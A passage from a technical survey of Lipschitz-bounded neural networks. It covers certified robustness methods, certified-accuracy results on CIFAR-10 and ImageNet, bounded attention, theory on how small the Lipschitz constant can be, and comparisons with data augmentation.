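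Calibration gives a reason to prefer one L over another, but someone who needs a particular certified radius may want a different L. Chiron and colleagues adjust the loss's offset to trade off accuracy and robustness while keeping the network calibrated.

GloRo, the method of Leino and colleagues, treats certification as classification by adding an extra class, "no prediction". In the single-constant version, this class's score is the runner-up's score plus √2·L·r. If "cat" scores 7.1, "dog" scores 5.0 and L is 5, the extra class scores 6.0 at r = 0.14, so "cat" wins and the prediction is certified. At r = 0.30 the extra class scores 7.12, so the network abstains. Training applies ordinary cross-entropy to all the classes. Because the extra class is never the correct label, this pushes the true class's score above it.

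Lai and colleagues argue that a 1-Lipschitz network lacks the capacity to give every image a large margin. Their *annealed loss* therefore spends less effort on images that already have one:

−t · (1 − p)^β · ln p,

where p is the true class's probability after the offset and temperature. With β = 2, the extra factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0025 at p = 0.95. In their comparison, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with an added reward for large margins, and 0.284 with the annealed loss. The reward for large margins also spread the radii out more, which fits the argument that it spends capacity on images that are already safe.

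### Certified accuracy from 2021 to 2026

These networks were trained on CIFAR-10 without generated images. BRONet combines the block reflector layer with the annealed loss. LiResNet limits the Lipschitz constants of its layers with a penalty based on power iteration.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
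| Cayley (2021) | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL (2022) | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CPL (2022) | 236 | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| SLL (2023) | 236 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet (2024) | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small (2026) | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large (2026) | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

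Certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by almost 12 percentage points in five years. AOL still has the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, but the lowest accuracy on unaltered images in the table. The large LipNeXt has lower certified accuracy at 108/255 than the small one, and Hu and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell when they enlarged the network further. They attribute this to robust overfitting, which they reduced by adding generated images.

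LipNeXt's 73.2% isn't comparable to the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached under AutoAttack. The first figure is certified at a Euclidean radius of 0.14, while the second comes from attacks at a maximum-norm radius of 8/255.

The choice of layer explains less of the progress than it appears to in the table, because the networks also differ in size, architecture and loss. Lai and colleagues put seven types of layer into the same basic architecture and trained them with the same loss and the same mix of real and generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The Cayley layer from 2021 reached 77.7%, although memory limits allowed it half as many layers as the block reflector, which scored highest.

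An earlier controlled comparison by Prach, Brau, Buttazzo and Lampert (2024) covered memory and speed as well as certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues, who include one of its authors, cite it as evidence that residual connections improve performance. They decline to rank the layers, because the best choice depends on the available memory and computing power, the architecture and the required radius.

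ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is much harder. At a radius of 36/255, BRONet certified 37.6% of test images with 86 million parameters, and LipNeXt certified 41.2% with 2 billion, about 23 times as many. LipNeXt's accuracy on unaltered images was 57.0%. A separate 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt, trained for a radius of 1, had an accuracy of only 41.0% on unaltered images but certified 22.4% at that radius, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet.

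Larger networks may still improve certified accuracy. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. LipNeXt is the newest image-classifier design that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 tutorial.

### Attention on bounded inputs

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, so it doesn't fit this approach. A transformer represents each token, a piece of text or image, as a vector. To update a token, attention compares it with the others through dot products, turns the results into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average.

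Suppose a token with value q attends to two others, with values R and −R, and all the weight matrices equal 1. The weights are proportional to e^(qR) and e^(−qR), so the output is

R · tanh(qR).

Its slope at q = 0 is R². If the two tokens have values of 10 and −10, the output changes 100 times as fast as q near that point, and larger values increase the slope without limit.

For tokens of length at most R, *Stability of Measure-to-Measure Transformers on Sub-Gaussian Data* (2026) bounds the Lipschitz constant with respect to q by R² times the norms of three weight matrices. This equals the slope in the example. Its bound with respect to the other tokens is far larger because it contains the exponential of a multiple of R times the length of q. If all the norms are 1 and every token has length at most 2, that bound is about 44 million. *How Smooth Is Attention?* by Castin, Ablin and Peyré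 shows that on any bounded region the constant for n tokens grows no faster than √n.

Several designs replace the dot product in self-attention. Kim and colleagues use the negative squared distance between tokens, which gives a finite constant that grows as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer (2023) uses a scaled cosine similarity and also replaces the normalisation and residual layers.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) applies the subtraction trick from CPL to attention. Each layer subtracts η times the attention output from the token, and larger tokens require a smaller η. In the example this gives q − ηR·tanh(qR), whose slope stays between −1 and 1 when η = 2/R². The layer is 1-Lipschitz in q when the other tokens are fixed. Its Lipschitz constant with respect to the other tokens is finite but can exceed 1.

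Some vision models try to keep more of the standard transformer. Gupta and Verma (2023) start from pre-trained weights in *CertViT* because training large Lipschitz-bounded transformers from scratch takes too much computation. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) adapt a shift-based transformer in *LipShiFT* and found that training for large margins acts as a strong regulariser. According to Brau and colleagues, no transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

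### Language models with enforced bounds

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how much a guaranteed bound costs a language model. They measured changes by the root-mean-square size of the most affected token vector. Their transformers differ from standard ones in three main ways:

- Attention divides the dot products by the vectors' dimension d instead of √d, which makes it 1-Lipschitz when the token vectors have size at most 1.
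- Each of the N residual layers outputs (N − 1)/N of its input plus 1/N of its block's output, so a 1-Lipschitz block gives a 1-Lipschitz layer.
- After every update, the training program limits the norm of each weight matrix.

A small model trained on Shakespeare's text reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. On internet text, a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of the next tokens correctly, against 39.4% for an unrestricted baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to allow matrix norms of up to 16, which raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. They also trained on four times as much text.

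A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee because it limits the output change to 1 only for input changes too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent. The true constant may be far lower, since the largest observed internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. These smaller values make the constraint promising for stable training, but they don't prove that the network is robust.

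### Certifying changes to text

Even a small Lipschitz bound on token vectors doesn't directly protect against a spelling mistake, because replacing one token can change its vector a lot. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) makes all the linear operations in attention orthogonal and reports better certification than earlier transformer methods on several language tasks.

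Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) instead used the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. For example, "cat" and "cart" are one edit apart. Brau and colleagues explain that the method bounds each layer's Lipschitz constant with respect to an extended version of this distance. A single run of the network then gives a certified radius, measured in edits. Since edits come in whole numbers, a radius of 1.7 protects against one edit and a radius of 0.9 against none.

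Knowledge continuity, which Sun, Ma and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares changes in the loss with distances between the network's internal representations. It needs no distance between inputs, so the same definition applies to text and images. To apply such a guarantee to particular edits of an input, one must also know how far those edits can move the representations.

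## How small the constant can be without losing accuracy

The 1-Lipschitz image classifiers described so far are less accurate than ordinary ones. Either the tasks require scores that change steeply with the input, or the architectures and training methods limit accuracy. Measurements of image datasets support the second explanation, though they don't fully rule out the first.

### The floor that the data set

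Suppose two inputs are 2r apart and must receive scores of −1 and +1. The score changes by 2 over a distance of 2r, so the Lipschitz constant L is at least 1/r. Shrinking the scores reduces this lower bound but doesn't enlarge the guaranteed radius.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far apart differently labelled images are in the maximum norm. For every training and test image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. The last column is 2 divided by the distance between the closest two training images with different labels.

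| Images | Usual attack radius | Closest training pair | Closest test–training pair | Smallest L for scores of ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 9.4 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 21.3 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 11.1 |

A classifier can be correct throughout a given radius around every image if the closest pair is more than twice that radius apart. All four datasets meet this condition, and CIFAR-10's closest training pair is almost seven times the attack radius apart. The SVHN figure excludes three of 73,257 images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and very noisy images.

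Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, also measured Euclidean distances and found that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. Half that distance is 2.29, about 16 times the usual benchmark radius of 0.14.

### An accurate classifier with L = 1/r

Yang and colleagues prove that separation is enough for a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart. Give each class i the score

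fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest possible image of class i) / r,

and predict the class with the lowest score.

1. Moving the input by a distance d changes its distance to any set of images by at most d, so each score changes by at most d/r.
2. At an image of class y, the score of y is 0 and every other score is at least 2.
3. After a move of less than r, the score of y is still below 1 and every other score is above 1, so the prediction is still y.

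By the theorem, each score has a local constant of 1/r around the data. Step 1 holds everywhere, so 1/r also bounds each score's global constant. With two classes, a single score can replace the pair. It is the distance to the negative class minus the distance to the positive class, divided by 2r. For the earlier training points at 0 and 1, this gives the straight score, 2x − 1.

This construction requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. A developer has only the training images, and using those instead produces a nearest-neighbour classifier. Huster and colleagues, who gave a similar construction two years earlier, expect theirs to do poorly on new images. The theorem therefore shows that an accurate classifier with a small L exists, but not that anyone can learn one from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) makes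 this distinction precise.

### Local constants under different training methods

Yang and colleagues then measured the local constants that training achieves in practice. Around each test image, they ran a ten-step search within the attack radius for the steepest change in the network's outputs, then averaged the results. They added up the absolute changes in all the outputs, so these local constants aren't comparable with the floors in the previous table. The search can also miss the steepest change.

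The table compares ordinary training with five other methods. The local-linearity penalty discourages curvature in the loss near training images, and robust self-training mixes the losses on clean and attacked images. "Attacked" is accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack, which probably overstates robustness.

| Training | CIFAR-10: clean | Attacked | Local constant | Restricted ImageNet: clean | Attacked | Local constant |
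|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 426 | 93.5% | 7.9% | 32,229 |
| Gradient penalty | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 | 88.5% | 62.1% | 887 |
| Local-linearity penalty | 91.4% | 22.1% | 94.7 | 93.4% | 52.6% | 4,796 |
| Robust self-training (λ = 2) | 83.9% | 41.8% | 23.8 | 91.1% | 81.4% | 394 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 | 90.3% | 82.3% | 288 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 | 92.3% | 79.9% | 2,145 |
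| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 | 88.9% | 82.1% | 201 |

The most robust networks generally have small local constants, but a small constant is not enough, because robustness also depends on how large the margins are. On CIFAR-10, the gradient penalty and the weaker version of TRADES produced almost the same constant, yet TRADES was twice as accurate under attack.

The networks were much more accurate on training images than on test images. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and about 93% of attacked ones, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% for test images. The network could evidently represent a function that was accurate and robust on the training set, but it did not generalise. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute the trade-off to current training methods.

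One attempt to narrow the gap used dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and lowered the local constant from 13.1 to 8.1, with almost no change in clean accuracy. But with adversarial training and robust self-training, dropout raised the constant on CIFAR-10 and slightly lowered accuracy under attack.

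### The argument that accuracy and robustness conflict

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones were generally less robust. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that this conflict can be unavoidable. Yang and colleagues describe the artificial data used in that argument. One feature usually equals the label, −1 or +1. Each of the others is mostly noise, with an average slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

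For example, suppose the first feature is right 95% of the time, and there are 10,000 noisy features with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of +0.03 or −0.03, depending on the label. The mean of the noisy features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who moves every feature by 0.06 can reverse the averages, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature stays at 95% under the same attack. Accuracy above 95% therefore requires using the noisy features, which makes the classifier vulnerable.

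Yang and colleagues reply that this example violates both of their assumptions. The noise is unbounded, so inputs from the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together. The proof also requires an attack at least as large as the distance between the two class averages, but the usual attacks on images are much smaller than the distance between classes.

However, measuring separation in a sample can't settle the dispute. Two inputs drawn from the artificial data almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one of the 10,000 noisy features. A sample of 50,000 would therefore look extremely well separated in the maximum norm, even though an attack of 0.06 is enough to cause the conflict. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover particular training and test sets and don't prove that perfect accuracy and robustness are possible on all future images. Human vision is stronger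 evidence that photographs don't force the conflict, at least for changes too small to hide the object. Prach and Lampert point out that people classify images accurately and aren't affected by small perturbations.

### The objection from the absolute value

Even if the data allow a small L, the network must be able to represent a suitable function whose constant can be proved small. Huster and colleagues argue that ReLU networks can't do this when the proof multiplies the layer norms. Their simplest example is the network for |x|, whose layer norms multiply to 2 although L = 1.

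One can prove a more general limit for the maximum norm by following the network's slope along a straight line through the input space. Let I be the sum of all the changes in slope along the line, plus the absolute slopes at its two far ends.

1. After the first affine layer, each neuron has a constant slope w, so I = 2|w|.
2. Applying a ReLU cannot increase I.
3. For a weighted sum of neurons, I is at most the sum of their separate values, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight.

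If the layer norms multiply to k, I is therefore at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end, so I = 4 and k must be at least 2. A zigzag with slopes of ±1 and nine turns has I = 9 × 2 + 2 = 20, so k must be at least 10 even though L is still 1. A certificate based on k would then give at most a tenth of the radius that one based on L gives. The sine function also has L = 1, but it turns infinitely often, so no network with a finite k can approximate it closely over the whole line.

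Huster and colleagues say that the limit extends to the Euclidean norm because a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum-norm equivalent. That inequality fails for the column (1, 1), which has a spectral norm of √2 and a maximum-norm equivalent of 1. The theorem therefore supports their claim only for the maximum norm.

They found a similar problem in both norms when they trained a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST and penalised the product of its layer norms. A moderate penalty enlarged the certified radii, but a stronger one reduced accuracy on clean images and eventually stopped enlarging the radii. The same happened on the training images, so the network was under-fitting.

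### Sorting, rescaling and residual layers

The objection applies to a particular combination of activation and bound. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) answers it by replacing the ReLU with GroupSort, which generalizes MaxMin. Sorting computes the maximum and minimum of two values without increasing the norm product.

Suppose a family of 1-Lipschitz functions contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members. The family can then approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output on a closed and bounded set if, for every such function f and any two points in the set, some member equals f at both points.

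1. Fix a point x and a small error ε. For every other point y, choose a member that equals f at x and y. It stays above f − ε near y.
2. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the set. The maximum of the corresponding members stays above f − ε everywhere and still equals f at x.
3. Do this for every x. Each resulting function stays below f + ε near its own x, and the minimum of finitely many of them stays within ε of f everywhere.

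Anil and colleagues prove that norm-limited GroupSort networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded domain as closely as desired. Multiplying the output by K extends the result to functions with a Lipschitz constant of K. The theorem allows any number of layers, and *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that nobody had proved a version with a fixed depth. The theorem also uses the maximum norm for the hidden layers, and Brau and colleagues caution that the result doesn't immediately carry over to the Euclidean norm, which most certificates use.

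For classification, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that requiring a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't lower the best possible accuracy, because dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without moving its decision boundary. They also prove that for practically any two-class boundary, however jagged, some 1-Lipschitz score is positive on one side and negative on the other. One such score is the distance to the boundary, with a minus sign on one side. Among all 1-Lipschitz scores with that boundary, it gives the largest certificates, which equal the true distances.

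A 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-100 with random labels reached 99.96% accuracy, so it could memorise labels that had nothing to do with the images. A limit on L restricts the margins a network can produce without restricting the labels it can learn. The high accuracy doesn't show that the network was robust, because a correct label requires only the right sign or ranking of scores, and the margins may be tiny.

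Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, show that ReLUs are adequate too if the network uses the subtracting residual layers described earlier. With W = (−1/√2, 1/√2), no bias and a step size of 2, such a layer computes

(x₁, x₂) → (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)).

This is the same operation as MaxMin. Any continuous function made of finitely many affine pieces is a maximum of minimums of those pieces. If the function is 1-Lipschitz, no piece needs a slope above 1. These residual networks can therefore represent every 1-Lipschitz function of this kind exactly and approximate every other single-output 1-Lipschitz function.

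The first version of the theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but doesn't limit the norm of the first layer. Computing many affine pieces at once can require a large norm there, since even copying x into two entries multiplies distances by √2. Developers usually limit the first layer's norm to 1, and this version doesn't cover those networks. A second version sets explicit limits on every layer and fixes the width at d + 3 for d inputs, or 3,075 for CIFAR-10. Its networks compute the pieces one at a time, so complicated functions need many layers. For functions with several outputs, Murari and colleagues prove that similar networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function, but those networks may not be 1-Lipschitz themselves.

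### The law of robustness

Approximation theorems allow networks of any size. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, ask how small L can be when the size is limited. They consider n inputs spread at random over a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions, each with a random label of −1 or +1. Their conjecture is that any two-layer network with k neurons that fits all the labels has

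L ≥ c√(n/k)

for some constant c. Each neuron has about d weights, so the network has about p = kd parameters and the bound is proportional to √(nd/p).

With one neuron for each of the n inputs, a small L is easy to achieve. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far apart, so the neuron 10 · ReLU(xᵢ·x − 0.9) is active only near its own input xᵢ. Adding n such neurons with the right signs fits every label with L = 10. With only k neurons, each one has to fit m = n/k inputs at once, and its weight vector needs a length of roughly √m. About n/d neurons are enough to fit the labels, but L is then of order √d.

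Bubeck and colleagues proved special cases of the conjecture. In 2021, Bubeck and Sellke proved a general version for deep networks and other models with p parameters. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the argument runs as follows:

1. On data like these, a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays more than about L/√d from its average.
2. The chance that one fixed function matches n random labels is therefore about e^(−nd/L²).
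3. If the weights are not enormous, p parameters can produce only about e^p meaningfully different functions.
4. One of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least nd/L², so L must be at least √(nd/p).

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images and input dimension d = 3,072. For a network with p = 10 million parameters, the formula gives √15.4, or about 4, ignoring constants.

That figure assumes images of length 1. A CIFAR-10 image with every entry at 0.5 has a Euclidean length of 27.7, so on the usual 0-to-1 scale the figure is closer to 0.14. Some differently labelled images are less than 4.58 apart, so scores of ±1 already require an L above 0.44. At this size, the law of robustness therefore gives a weaker lower bound on L than the distance between images does.

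The assumptions also fit photographs poorly. The theorem applies when a network fits noisy labels more closely than the noise justifies, but most CIFAR-10 labels are correct. The theorem also requires Lipschitz functions to concentrate around their averages as they do on a high-dimensional sphere. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that photographs of one class vary in only about 20 dimensions, and using d = 20 would reduce the bound from 4 to 0.3. Wu, Huang and Zhang later dropped the concentration assumption and proved a weaker bound of order √(n/p), which is 0.07 here.

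The omitted constants may matter even more. Husain and Balle prove the two-layer conjecture for networks with limited weights in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021). The constant in their general theorem is about 0.007, though they didn't try to optimise it. Multiplying 4 by 0.007 gives a lower bound on L of about 0.03, but any function that fits both labels on a sphere of radius 1 already has L ≥ 1, because no two points are more than 2 apart.

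Their lower bound on L for deeper networks falls exponentially as layers are added. The weaker bound allows small constants in principle, without proving that deep networks achieve them. The law of robustness gives reason to expect that small networks can't memorise noisy labels smoothly, but it doesn't predict the L that an image classifier needs.

### Choosing L and the temperature

If a 1-Lipschitz network can match any boundary, the loss determines which boundary it learns. Béthune and colleagues show that a poorly chosen loss can reduce accuracy even when a perfect classifier is available. Their temperature multiplies the scores, while t in the offset cross-entropy divides them, so a low temperature in their paper corresponds to a high t.

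Consider four points on a line. The negative class has 60% of its inputs at 0 and 40% at 2, and the positive class has 40% at 1 and 60% at 3. Both of these scores have L = 1:

- The zigzag score is −0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 at the four points. It classifies everything correctly, with an average signed score of 0.5 (counting a score as negative when it favours the wrong class).
- The straight score x − 1.5 has an average signed score of 0.7 but misclassifies the inputs at 1 and 2, so its accuracy is 60%.

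At temperature t = 1, the cross-entropy is 0.474 for the zigzag and 0.510 for the straight score, so the accurate zigzag has the lower loss. At t = 10, the losses are 0.668 and 0.660, so the straight score has the lower loss. At very high temperatures, minimizing the loss is nearly the same as maximizing the average signed score, so a few large margins can outweigh many errors.

In ordinary networks trained with cross-entropy, by contrast, L grows without limit, because a network that classifies every training image correctly can always reduce its loss by enlarging its scores. In one MNIST experiment by Béthune and colleagues, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed near 99%. Much of L may therefore contribute nothing to these networks' accuracy.

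Since lowering the temperature t has the same effect as raising L, a developer can fix L at 1 and tune only t. Brau and colleagues give √2 · r as a typical offset. Training should start at a low temperature, where the network can fit the training images. The developer can then raise t until certified accuracy at the required radius stops improving on held-out images. Before training, it is worth checking how many pairs of training images with different labels lie less than 2r apart.

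An under-fitted network has low accuracy even on its training images, and its test accuracy is similar. Béthune and colleagues trained on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images. At high t, training and validation accuracy came together but levelled off too low. At low t, the network fitted the training set better but needed more images to bring validation accuracy close to training accuracy.

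Yang and colleagues' MNIST results show the same pattern when the penalty is too strong. Raising the TRADES penalty from β = 1 to β = 6 on a small network reduced its local Lipschitz constant from 9.7 to 2.9, but training accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.5% and accuracy under attack fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. Test accuracy at β = 6 was also 97.5%. A larger network with the same β = 6 reached 99.6% on both training and test images and 98.7% under attack, even though its local constant was lower, at 1.4.

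The remedy for low training accuracy is therefore a lower temperature, a weaker penalty or a larger network. If enlarging the network doesn't help, as Huster and colleagues found with ReLUs and norm products, the cause is more likely to be the activation function or the bound. High training accuracy with much lower test accuracy, as in the CIFAR-10 results, is overfitting, which a larger L would not fix.

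## Lipschitz regularisation compared with data augmentation

The usual remedy for overfitting is more training data, or more varied data. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images, or entirely new ones, and leaves the rest of the training procedure alone. Lipschitz regularisation leaves the data alone and limits how steeply the scores can change. How far one can stand in for the other depends on the kind of augmentation:

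- *random noise* adds a small random number to every pixel value;
- *label-preserving transformations* shift, flip, rotate or crop an image without changing what it shows;
- *generated images* come from a separate model that imitates the training set.

### Random noise as a penalty on the gradient

Noise augmentation is the closest of the three to a Lipschitz penalty. Take a network with a single score f and the squared loss (f(x) − y)². Add noise ν to the input, with independent entries of mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When σ is small,

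f(x + ν) ≈ f(x) + g·ν + ½νᵀHν,

where g is the gradient of f at x and H is the matrix of second derivatives. Put this into the loss and average over the noise. Terms with a single factor of ν average to zero, and the square of each entry averages to σ², so

average loss ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖g‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·tr H,

where tr H is the sum of the diagonal entries of H.

The middle term penalises the squared gradient. The last term has no lower limit, so trying to minimise it directly causes problems. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise Is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed that training can omit it, leaving only a penalty on first derivatives. This works because training pulls f(x) towards the average label of inputs like x, where the positive and negative errors in the last term cancel. Bishop also proposed minimising the gradient term directly instead of adding noise, an approach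 similar to the gradient penalties described earlier.

Most classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which weakens the penalty when predictions are confident. For two classes, with score gap s and probability p for the correct class, the same steps give a penalty of ½σ²·p(1 − p)·‖∇s‖², ignoring the curvature of s. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to 0.0099 at p = 0.99, so training with small noise barely penalises a steep slope at images the network classifies with high confidence.

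The noise penalty is also an average, while an attacker looks for a maximum. If the gradient has length 1 at 99 images and 50 at one image, the mean squared length is about 26, the same as if every gradient had length 5.1.

The direction of a change matters even more. A random change to a CIFAR-10 image typically moves the score only about 1/55 as far as a change of the same length along the gradient. To move the score as far as an attack of length 0.14, random noise needs a standard deviation of 0.14 in every entry, which makes its total length about 7.8. Training on noise no longer than the expected attacks therefore does little to protect against them.

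### Shifts, blur and brightness

Label-preserving transformations often move an image much further than any certified radius. Brightening a CIFAR-10 image by adding 0.05 to every entry moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.8, about 20 times the usual benchmark radius of 0.14. Shifting an image of alternating black and white one-pixel-wide columns sideways by a single pixel moves it 55.4.

In a 1-Lipschitz network, a change of length 2.8 could in principle close a score gap of 3.9. The 1-Lipschitz network that Brau and colleagues plotted had a margin of 0.34. Its prediction might well survive slight brightening, but its Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee this. Adding brightened or shifted copies to the training set trains the network on such changes directly, so augmentation is the better first choice against blur, fog or a badly aligned camera.

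The weakness of data augmentation is that its benefit may not extend to other kinds of change. Usama and Chang, reviewing earlier work on degraded photographs, report that networks fine-tuned on distorted images did better on noisy images but poorly on kinds of distortion they hadn't been trained on. They compared their own Lipschitz penalty with ordinary training but not with training on the same noisy copies, so their results can't show whether using those copies in the penalty works better than simply adding them to the training data.

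### A direct comparison on clothing and traffic signs

Casadio and colleagues compared Lipschitz regularisation with data augmentation on Fashion-MNIST and a reduced set of German traffic signs. The traffic-sign set had 12,660 training and 4,170 test images in ten classes, all cropped to 48 × 48 greyscale pixels. Every network had one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs and ten output scores, limited to between −100 and 100.

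For augmentation, they added two copies of each training image, altered by at most 0.1 per pixel. One version chose the alterations at random and another used the one-step FGSM attack. The competing methods were adversarial training and three penalties, one each for breaking the tolerance, threshold and Lipschitz requirements defined earlier. For each penalty, a PGD attack searched the same radius of 0.1 for a violation. These were the accuracies on unaltered test images:

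| Training | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.2% | 92.4% |
| Random copies | 88.6% | 92.8% |
| FGSM copies | 88.8% | 94.5% |
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 83.5% |
| Tolerance penalty | 88.2% | 93.3% |
| Threshold penalty | 88.1% | 91.9% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 86.6% | 93.1% |

Augmentation gave the best accuracy on both datasets but the worst robustness. Under PGD attack, both kinds of augmented network did worse than the ordinary one. Adversarial training protected best against attacks on the tolerance and threshold requirements, followed by the Lipschitz penalty.

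Dimension partly explains this. If all 784 weights of a linear score on a clothing image have the same size, the worst change within 0.1 per pixel moves the score about 48 times as far as a typical random change within the same limit. For the larger traffic-sign images, the factor is 83. Random testing failed for the same reason. Random samples near the images met the tolerance requirement every time and the threshold requirement more than 98% of the time.

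It doesn't explain why augmentation made things worse, or why the FGSM copies also failed even though they are perturbed in a harmful direction. Network size seems to be part of the reason. When Casadio and colleagues repeated the test with an 18-layer convolutional network, augmentation did better than ordinary training but worse than every penalty.

They then tried to prove robustness instead of attacking the networks. They cut the hidden layer to 30 neurons and ran Marabou, a program that checks whether a requirement holds at every input in a region, on 200 test images. This part of the study did not include an augmented network. The table gives the share of images for which Marabou proved that the correct class, or the tolerance of 10, holds throughout the radius of 0.1.

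| Training | Clothing: class | Clothing: tolerance | Signs: class | Signs: tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Threshold penalty | 2.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Tolerance penalty | 2.0% | 65.8% | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Lipschitz penalty | 34.0% | 100.0% | 4.5% | 97.0% |

No network provably met the Lipschitz requirement at even one image, including the networks trained for it. The two results are compatible, because a score can stay within a tolerance while changing faster than L allows. Casadio and colleagues say that verifying Lipschitz robustness is not yet feasible for solvers like Marabou, so some of the zeros may reflect the solver's limits more than the networks' behaviour.

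The 100% and 97% are less impressive than they look, because shrinking all the scores is enough to meet a fixed tolerance. The class columns don't have this problem. They show that the Lipschitz penalty helped a good deal on clothing but only slightly on traffic signs.

The study is a limited test of augmentation. It used only two copies per image, all within the attack radius, so it didn't test shifts or rotations. The Lipschitz penalty also had an advantage because a PGD attack chose its training points. Some of its lead over random copies must come from that search, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the search from that of the Lipschitz requirement.

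### Adding generated images to Lipschitz networks

Lipschitz regularisation and data augmentation can be combined. The best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 come from networks that have a limited Lipschitz constant and also train on generated images. Lai and colleagues added 4 million generated images to the 50,000 real ones, and Hu and colleagues also used generated images to train LipNeXt. In both cases, certified accuracy was higher than for the same designs trained without generated images.

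| Network | Accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 87.0% (+6.0) | 78.1% (+8.3) | 66.1% (+9.8) | 53.1% (+10.2) |
| BRONet | 87.2% (+5.6) | 78.3% (+7.7) | 67.4% (+10.2) | 54.5% (+12.0) |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | 88.2% (+3.2) | 79.2% (+6.0) | 68.0% (+9.2) | 54.9% (+11.6) |

The extra images help most at the larger radii, and they matter more than the choice of layer. BRONet gained 7.7 points from them at a radius of 36/255, while the seven layer types that Lai and colleagues compared on the same images differed by only 1.9 points.

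Generated images also made a larger LipNeXt worthwhile. A 512-million-parameter version trained with them reached 81.7% at 36/255 and 92.7% accuracy on unaltered images.

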